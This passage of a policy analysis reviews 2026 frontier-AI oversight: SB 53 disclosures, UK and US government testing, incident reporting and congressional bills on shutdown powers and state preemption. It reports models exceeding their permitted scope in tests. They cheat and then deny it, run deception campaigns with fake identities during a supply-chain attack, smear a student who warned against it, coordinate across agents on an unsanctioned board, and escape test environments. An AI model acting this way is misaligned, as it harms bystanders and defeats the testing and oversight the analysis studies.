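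The American official could act sooner than the AI Office. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has working arrangements with the main developers and could begin testing as soon as Heron's developer agreed. The AI Office would have to consult the AI Board, whose next meeting is due in early March. To test Heron before the launch, it would presumably have to consult the Board in writing. The developer could also leave Europe out of the launch. It would lose European customers, but this would remove much of the Commission's legal claim to see Heron. A criminal outside Europe could still use the model to attack a European hospital.

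## How much has monitoring revealed?

The events of 2026 gave the first real evidence of how well these arrangements work. California's disclosure law was in force all year, government institutes tested new models, and AI systems broke into outside networks often enough to show how quickly such break-ins are discovered. Governments have learned the most so far from outside testing. Published documents have mainly described what developers intend to do, and there is no sign that the year's best-known break-ins came to light because of a legal duty to report incidents.

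### A year of published documents

*Trust but Verify*, a study by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, appeared in November 2026, about a year after SB 53 passed. It starts from an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. On this view, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own risk management and publish the evidence behind it, and public bodies then verify their claims.

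The paper supports the law as a first step, but many of its recommendations concern verification. It says California needs more capacity to evaluate models and needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also says the state needs to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over all the work of developing better AI. It treats some basic choices as still open, including how detailed a safety framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

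The frameworks will be hard to compare until the state settles how detailed they must be. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) notes that SB 53 doesn't define an adequate risk assessment or require any particular test. One developer could test its model on 20 newly discovered software flaws with the safeguards off, while another could give its model a multiple-choice quiz about hacking. If both published summaries concluding that the risk was acceptable, a reader could not tell from those conclusions which model was more dangerous.

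Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) says the law, SB 53, provides only "disclosure of intentions". That is a little harsh, because the analysis scores SB 53 against principles that reward bans on deployment and compulsory audits, and a law that only asks for information was bound to score badly. But its complaint about the lack of verification doesn't depend on the scores. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. SB 53 gives officials no right to examine a model, so Carnegie's description of public bodies verifying companies' claims is more a plan than an account of what the law lets officials do.

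The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the laws had some effect. It also found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits, and don't always clearly say who makes decisions. Without thresholds and named decision-makers, outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed the company's own danger line or who chose to release it if it has. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but anyone can check its criticisms against the published frameworks.

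Outsiders can't yet judge the confidential documents. A developer on the standard three-month schedule should have sent California several summaries of the risks from using its models internally by now, but the public can't read them. The state will publish a yearly digest of incidents, but the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires it to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Those exceptions could remove most of what a researcher would want to know about how a model broke out.

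### What Britain's testers found

AISI has produced the most informative public results. On July 21, 2026, it announced that every model it had tested on hacking tasks had tried to cheat at least some of the time (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). AISI counts a model as cheating when it does something forbidden or out of scope to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When testers asked afterwards, the models often failed to admit what they had done.

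Four days later AISI began a set of runs in which the cheating affected real people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the runs were meant to compare an existing cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with a new one. Seven models completed 122 runs across the two ranges. Working as an agent, each model had to break into the simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

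AISI gave the agents access to the live internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't cover how the agents could use the internet.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet:

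| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five. That rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and followed the instructions.

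In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will install. It looked up the maintainers of an open-source project and proposed a change to the project's code. It then created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting the change.

SC Media (2026) identifies the project as myNetwork. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change would install malware. The agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and used another fake account to discredit him. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

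The runs show that a leading model can carry on a campaign of deception for days without being asked to. AISI admits that it misconfigured the task in some runs, so that an agent wrongly believed it could not succeed without going beyond its instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The institute is also unsure how far the agent understood that its targets were real. It tested the model without some of the safeguards in the version that customers use, so the runs don't show how often that version would do the same.

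AISI later reported the same kind of behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, this time entirely in simulation. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Sol "went beyond the authorized target" 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to the launch announcement quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The two sets of results are compatible, because different tests give a model different opportunities to misbehave. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's numbers would have concluded that the newer model was much safer, whereas in AISI's test it was more than four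 times as likely to attack a bystander. This is the best evidence so far that governments learn something from outside testers that a developer's own tests would not reveal.

Disclosure helped in this case too. Socket, which sells software security tools, notes that the launch announcement left out the independent findings but that OpenAI's system card, published alongside it, described them.

The results of American government testing are harder to judge, because some of what the public knows is second-hand. For example, the public knows CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic's account.

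### Who noticed the break-ins?

Incident reports are supposed to cover what tests and published documents miss. The table shows how four cases from 2026 became known. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and reporting by Fortune. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

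| Case | When it happened | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30 | Three months or more for the earliest |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | It came to notice on September 10 | 84 days |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 | Five days from the start until the public knew; nine until OpenAI knew its role |
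| Agents target real people during AISI's tests | July 25–28 | AISI's security team spotted unusual traffic on July 28; AISI told the public on August 4 | Up to three days until AISI knew; ten until the public did |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim raised the alarm. Axios reported that Hugging Face's staff analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because the safeguards on leading American models hindered their work. OpenAI had the records that could identify the attacker, but didn't connect them to the attack until four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

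Most of the detail came on August 26, when METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test was scored. California's law would not have required an incident report to include details this specific.

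California did not require a report of the attack. The state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Anthropic disclosed its breaches itself, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. The attack on Hugging Face may have prompted Anthropic to search its old records, but that is a guess. The affected tests dated back to April, and a malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. If Anthropic had known about the breaches in May, American reporting laws probably would not have required it to tell anyone. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches.

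The Medicare case exposes a different weakness in the states' reporting deadlines. They depend on when the developer learns of an incident, so they would not have shortened the 84 days before anyone noticed this one. To shorten that period, developers would have to monitor running models closely. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI now wants SB 53 to make developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording would fit the attack on Hugging Face, but it fits less well when an agent uses fake identities to trick a volunteer into accepting bad code.

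AISI found its own incident much faster because it controlled the machines and held the logs, so it didn't need a report from anyone else. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. But Demir probably noticed before AISI did, since the agent was still running and could argue with him. Also on August 4, a second outside tester disclosed further cases involving Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

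The public therefore learned about these break-ins mostly from a victim, developers who chose to speak, and testers. Governor Newsom responded on September 18 by ordering state agencies to recommend ways to extend incident reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### What tests miss

Testers can miss behaviour they aren't looking for. AISI's July runs compared two cyber ranges, and nobody was measuring whether an agent would deceive strangers. The security team noticed the behaviour only because an agent set off a general alarm by sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

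Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. More realistic tests reduce this problem, but realism also made the July runs dangerous. AISI has responded by restricting internet access and adding monitors that can block an agent in real time. These changes protect the public but make it harder to keep the tests realistic.

The supply of qualified people also limits monitoring, and not only at the European Commission's small evaluation unit. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Hirst and Hossain) reported that California's Attorney General was planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new laws. Governments and developers recruit from the same small group. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services,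 another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI.

Such moves spread knowledge, but they make independence harder to guarantee. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes a rule in AB 1405 meant to address this. An auditing firm may not assign anyone who was responsible for the audit's subject at the client company within the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it excludes some of the people who know the systems best. The federal government's classified cyber benchmark further limits who can do the testing, because testers need a security clearance.

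Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. AISI disclosed that it had misconfigured some of its tasks, so outsiders can account for the error when interpreting the results. If the National Security Agency made the same mistake in the classified benchmark, a dangerous model might score below the threshold, and no outside researcher could spot the error. The reasons for keeping the questions secret don't justify hiding how many runs the testers made, whether the safeguards were on, or how often the testers found errors in their own work.

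### Is partial information better than none?

Supporters of disclosure laws accept many of these limits. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to gather the information that future AI policy will need, which is close to Carnegie's argument. On this view, even partial information helps a government ask better questions the following year.

Events in California offer some support. On November 18, 2026, after a summer of reported break-ins, the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 published recommendations that go well beyond disclosure. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set minimum safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and collect more incident reports. The state could also order a model's shutdown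 in an emergency or limit recursive self-improvement. The release cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. The governor probably would not have proposed all this if the companies had kept those incidents to themselves.

That is a good argument for information in general but a weaker one for the existing reporting laws, because the state got most of the information that changed minds in Sacramento in other ways.

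Partial information can also do harm if officials mistake it for complete information. Fable 5 went through extensive testing before the jailbreak that led to its suspension became known. A clean test result only means that a particular group of people did not find a problem in the time they had. Politicians under pressure to approve a popular product may treat that result as proof of safety, a mistake that a government with no test results is unlikely to make.

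Whether monitoring is worthwhile is partly a factual question. If reporting duties work, authorities should learn of most serious incidents before journalists do, and sooner each year. California's first digest of AI incidents will be an early test. If it covers 2026 but omits the Hugging Face incident, it will lack the year's best-known case.

The value of testing depends on whether the results predict what happens after release. AISI's figures suggest that Astra, without its classifiers, is more likely than Sol to attack software suppliers. If the released versions show the same difference in real incidents, the test will have given a useful warning. If neither model attacks suppliers after release, the safeguards may be working, or the test may have measured a tendency that appears only in the laboratory. AISI would need to test Astra with its safeguards on to find out which.

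A warning is also worth little unless it changes someone's decision. OpenAI included the independent findings in Astra's system card when it released the model. The testing made customers safer if those findings led the company to tighten the model's safeguards. If OpenAI only published them, AISI still learned something important about Astra, but the public got the same model it would have had without the testing.

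## What would the bills in Congress add, and would they override the states?

Several bills in Congress would let a federal official halt a model after a warning like the one about Astra, but none had become law by early December 2026. The most developed, the FRONTIER Act, would also put much of what California, New York and Illinois require into federal law and stop the states from enforcing their own versions.

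### The main proposals

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the two then split the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee. The FRONTIER Act was introduced on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates it to June, which is probably a confusion with the draft.

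A few days after news of the attack on Hugging Face, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push in the new Congress. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act with a Republican colleague on November 10, according to MeriTalk.

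OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. Anthropic went further and gave members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, so far without Obernolte's agreement.

| Proposal | Who it covers | What developers report or show | Who can stop a model, and on what finding | Effect on state law |
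|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers by revenue and spending | Model reports and incidents; from larger developers also safety frameworks, audits and internal-use risks | Commerce Secretary, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Overrides state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Trahan's reported rewrite | No change reported | More kinds of incident; disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement | No change reported | Overrides only less strict state laws |
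| American AI Security Act | "Covered foundation models", which Commerce would define | The model itself, with training, test and deployment information, to the National Security Agency (NSA) | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | None reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | "Covered entities" | None reported | Homeland Security Secretary, when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents | None reported |
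| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers of advanced AI | None reported | Congress itself: a ban on releasing superintelligence, and a pause on advanced development until a new agency exists | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Safety plans, model reports, major incidents, outside reviews | A federal judge, at Commerce's request, if a near-term catastrophe is foreseeable | Overrides some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

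### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Every developer above it would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. A developer would count as "large" once it and its affiliates have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It would then also have to publish a safety framework, register with Commerce, hire an auditor every year and submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. The third tier, "very large", would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

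A developer has to meet both tests to move up a tier. A rich laboratory with no sales would therefore avoid the heavier duties, as it does in California, but they would apply once its sales reached $50 million. The Commerce Department could raise all the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, only Congress could bring those models back under the law.

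The incident rules would close the largest gap in the state laws. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody got hurt. When Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, broke into another company's server on January 11, its developer probably had no duty to tell California unless Heron had used deception. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would probably have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. This is uncertain because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". A developer might argue that it never lost control of a model it could have switched off at any moment.

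The bill would also require large developers to undergo a yearly check like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by Commerce, to judge whether their framework and safeguards are good enough. This organisation would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to Commerce at least every six months. Its work would also cover models that only the developer's employees use.

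Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it leaves the technical standards to these organisations instead of writing them into a statute, where they would soon be out of date.

The cost of this flexibility is a vague test. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Heron is worth $20 billion a year to the economy, and the auditor puts the chance that it helps to kill 10,000 people at one in 1,000 a year. If each life counts as $10 million, the expected loss is

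0.001 × 10,000 × $10 million = $100 million a year

and Heron passes easily. If the auditor thinks the disaster could kill 100 million people, the expected loss becomes $1 trillion a year and Heron fails badly. The verdict hangs on the size of a disaster that has never happened, and two honest auditors could disagree about that by a factor of 10,000.

The bill also doesn't make clear whether a developer has to follow its auditor's recommendations. The developer must reply within 14 days with what it has done or plans to do, and the auditor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill sets fines for hiding records or failing to reply, but not for disagreeing with the auditor. Commerce might fill this gap by regulation. Otherwise, a developer could publish a redacted report saying that its safeguards are inadequate and carry on, as long as the danger isn't imminent.

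### Forty-five days without a judge

If the danger is imminent, the auditor must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. None of the three state laws includes a similar power.

The bill's wording may give the Secretary more power than it first appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. That chance can be present today even if the disaster is years away. On a literal reading, the Secretary could halt almost any model that might one day contribute to a catastrophe. A court would probably give "imminent" more weight, but the sponsors could fix the wording with a short amendment requiring the disaster itself to be near.

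The procedure starts with a provisional order. If the Secretary served one on March 1, the day of Heron's launch, these would be the latest possible dates:

- March 11: the developer asks for a hearing.
- April 10: the Secretary holds the hearing and decides.
- April 15: the provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it.

A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Until a final order is issued, the developer can't challenge the evidence for a provisional order in court, though it can argue that the law itself is unconstitutional. Heron could therefore be off the market for a month and a half before any judge looked at the reasons. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and someone who did so wilfully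 could go to prison for up to ten years.

Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to persuade a federal court before halting a model, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. That protects developers better against an official with a grudge, but going to court first could waste hours if a model were already copying itself to other machines. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, because it lost Fable 5 for 18 days on the basis of a letter. The FRONTIER Act's order seems better for a real emergency, although the 45 days could be shorter.

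Both proposals would also limit the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through the Act's own procedure. A developer could sue if an official tried. If this had been the law in June 2026, an official who suspended Fable 5 on that ground would have had to state the basis for the order, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. But the official could still have used the export laws by giving another reason, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreigners.

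### What happens if the government misses its deadline?

The American AI Security Act comes much closer to licensing. It would require developers to submit a covered model to the NSA before first releasing it and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Reviewers would look for the ability to launch serious cyberattacks or to help build chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A review would take up to 30 days and could be extended once by 30 more. The developer could then generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

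If the government does not finish in time, however, the developer may go ahead. The agency therefore could not hold Heron back by being slow, as it could under ordinary licensing. The developer can also plan, because a model submitted by December 31 would be free to launch by March 1 at the latest, even if the NSA had not finished its work.

The public bears the risk under the rule. If five models arrived in one month and the NSA had testers for two, three could go on sale without a complete review, or the agency could rush out poorly supported recommendations to meet the deadline. A developer with something to hide would have a reason to submit its model at the busiest time. Customers might also assume that a review had found no problems when the agency had missed its deadline, unless it had to announce which had happened.

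The deadline is still sensible if Congress pays for enough testers. Without a deadline, officials could turn a review into an indefinite ban, and developers would have good reason to oppose reviews altogether. But with one, the safety standard would depend partly on staffing, and Congress would have to keep funding in line with the number of releases. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and put its GPT-6.2 models on sale 75 days later. At that pace, if each release needed a full 60-day review, the NSA would be working on OpenAI's models for most of the year.

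According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer says outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He has a fair point about classified cyber work. His bill does less to address the danger inside companies, because release triggers the review.

### A switch and a ban

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain "a technical capability" to shut their systems down. This requirement may prove more useful than the bill's shutdown order. To stop a model quickly, a company has to know where every copy is running, who can start new ones and which hosts to call, and it can't work all this out during an attack. The order would also come late. According to Crowell & Moring, the Homeland Security Secretary could issue it once a system has caused a catastrophic incident. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Commerce Secretary to act before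 the harm occurs.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the abilities to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down.

The bill's reach depends largely on whether a model must meet one of these criteria or all of them. If one were enough, the models that broke into Hugging Face would already count as superintelligent, and the bill would forbid the release of products much like those on sale today. If all were required, the ban would cover fewer models, but testers would need a reliable way to find out whether a model would resist being shut down.

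Other Democrats have similar plans. Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce a bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban both recursive self-improvement and superintelligence.

### Seventeen months of argument over state laws

Valid federal law is supreme, so Congress can displace state law on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. A president can't do this alone by order, so the Trump administration keeps going back to Congress.

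In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the first big attempt to override state AI laws, a ten-year moratorium, and a later attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones, which made it hard to defend to voters worried about AI.

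President Trump then put pressure on the states through an executive order in December 2025. It told the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the administration's approach. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the effort as stalled in the courts by June 2026. The White House had meanwhile published a legislative framework that again asked Congress to override state laws.

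Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would take away states' power to regulate how developers build AI models and, in exchange, have the federal government regulate the largest developers. Both parts would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Trahan's office told Saxena that the draft would override the frontier safety laws, parts of California's law on watermarking AI content, and the state's requirement that developers publish summaries of training data.

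Industry groups such as the Business Software Alliance supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, also objected, calling federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

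### What the July text would leave to the states

The July bill would take less power from the states, but it has no expiry date. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing catastrophic-risk rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. States could still apply general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets of this restriction.

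Those states could still base an argument on the word "new." California, for example, could tell a court that SB 53's duties are not new because they were already in force when Congress acted. The sponsors' summary and the ban on enforcing state rules, not just adopting them, both weigh against that reading. If the sponsors mean to end SB 53's reporting duties, they could avoid a lawsuit by saying so in the text.

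There are two more serious gaps. First, the clause covers every AI developer, while the federal duties begin at 10²⁶ operations. If a company trained a small model that was excellent at designing pathogens, a state could not make it report that danger, and the FRONTIER Act would not either. Second, the state rules would apparently lapse as soon as the bill became law, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. For up to six months, a developer that lost control of a model might not be legally required to tell anyone.

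Some state powers would probably survive. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, and whistleblowing isn't one of the three areas. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection, although the June draft did. Governor Newsom's November 18 proposal to let California order an emergency shutdown might also survive, since a shutdown isn't a disclosure, audit or report. His proposal to require independent testing almost certainly would not survive.

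States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue a developer for breaking the reporting rules, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. This would give states with no frontier AI law, such as Texas and Ohio, more oversight than they have now.

### A ceiling or a floor

The July bill would bar states from setting stricter rules than its own in the three areas it covers. Trahan's rewrite would let states keep or pass stricter laws and would override only weaker ones.

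The best case for a ceiling is that a frontier model is a national product and its worst risks are national too. Heron's developer trains one model for the whole country, and an engineered disease would spread beyond California. Federal officials can also use classified information about attackers, which an emergency office in Sacramento may never see. Supporters also say that fifty different laws would help China, an argument that MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes from Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican.

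The complaint about fifty different laws is stronger as a prediction than as a description of current law. Only three frontier laws exist, and they are close copies. But Newsom's proposals go far beyond what New York or Illinois has passed, and Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. A developer might soon have to test a model during training for one state and run a different test before release for another.

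Those who want a federal floor can point out that states have passed three frontier laws and Congress has passed none. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that state lawmakers have been a "backstop" for twenty years while Congress stalled, and that restricting them would be "a generational mistake". The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also opposes preemption.

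States can also correct mistakes faster. California found that its incident rule didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, and within about two months its governor had ordered agencies to recommend a broader one. If a federal law had a similar gap, a permanent federal ceiling would stop every state from filling it while Congress decided what to do.

A federal floor has its own difficulty, because laws often differ in kind as well as in strictness. One state might require a yearly audit by a firm chosen by the state, while the federal law required two audits a year by a federally licensed firm. A judge would probably have to decide which was stricter, after a long case.

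The June draft handled this conflict better than the July bill in one respect, because its ceiling would expire after three years. Developers would have one set of rules until then, and Congress would have to look at them again. If the federal rules had failed, the states could regulate again without needing a vote in Congress. Under the July bill, which covers a narrower subject and has no expiry date, states would have to trust Congress to keep a law on a fast-moving technology up to date.

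### After the November elections

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Bills lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors have to start again.

Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. They won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with a few undecided, and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan will be in the majority and may advance her version without Obernolte. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state senator, will join her in the House. A new caucus on AI safety and innovation already has more than two dozen House members from both parties.

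Most bills, however, need more than a majority in the Senate, because overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calculates that Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach 60. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which by his count means eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if every Democrat votes in favour. He thinks an AI bill could probably overcome a filibuster, but that overriding a veto would be pretty hard, at least without weakening the rules until they do little.

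President Trump opposes binding AI rules but wants to override state laws, so a ceiling is the obvious concession to offer him in return for his signature. Trahan's rewrite would remove much of that concession. The rewrite also suits her party, which will hold 30 governorships and has less reason than before to give up state power. A floor is therefore easier to pass in the new House, but the president is less likely to sign it.

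Congress can avoid a veto fight by adding measures to bills a president can hardly refuse, such as those that fund the government or the military. In early December, members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, with support from the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader. The frontier safety bills have not yet been attached to a bill of this kind. Wiblin suggests starting with funding for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and thinks there may be very large majorities for incident reports to Congress and whistleblower protection.

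Committees can also get information without passing a law. From January, Democratic chairs will be able to call company staff to testify under oath and to subpoena documents. They could ask which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training, how much computation the companies are using, and whether they have withheld any embarrassing test results. Within a few months, this could produce more information than the states' reporting laws have so far, but only as long as the chairs stay interested.

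### What do voters want?

Polls show wide support for stricter rules, but the wording matters. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. That question covers all of AI, so someone worried about deepfakes or chatbots for children would give the same answer as someone worried about escaped models.

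Wiblin cites two other results. About four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. And 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. The first result is more useful for this debate because it includes a downside of the rules. But it leaves out the downside that opponents of regulation stress most, falling behind China, and people might answer differently if it were included.

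In a November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. This is weak evidence of concern about frontier models, because the figure also covers data centers, which many voters blame for higher electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers. Wiblin, who wants stronger AI rules, ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the reasons for the Democratic victory.

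None of these questions was about whether the federal government or the states should write the rules. A voter who thinks the government has done too little could reasonably support the FRONTIER Act's audits, California's freedom to set stricter rules, or both.

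## Should open-weight models be watched in the same way?

Every shutdown power in these bills depends on a company that still controls the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no order to that developer can stop the copies on other people's machines. Governments can test open and closed models in much the same way, but an open-weight model needs its most rigorous tests before release, because most later supervision works only on closed models.

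### When a fault turns up after release

Suppose Heron, the hypothetical closed-weight model from earlier sections, goes on sale on March 1. On March 20 a researcher finds a prompt that gets it to write working attacks on hospital software. The developer can search its logs for other people who used the prompt, close their accounts and add a filter that protects every customer at once. Anthropic made this kind of repair to Fable 5 in June 2026, within 18 days. If Heron's weights were public, the developer could publish a safer version, but attackers would still have the old one.

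Many people use open-weight models through commercial hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks, which run the models on their own servers. A host can keep logs and close accounts too, but the customer can then move to another host or download the model.

| | Closed-weight model | Open-weight model on a commercial host | Private copy of an open-weight model |
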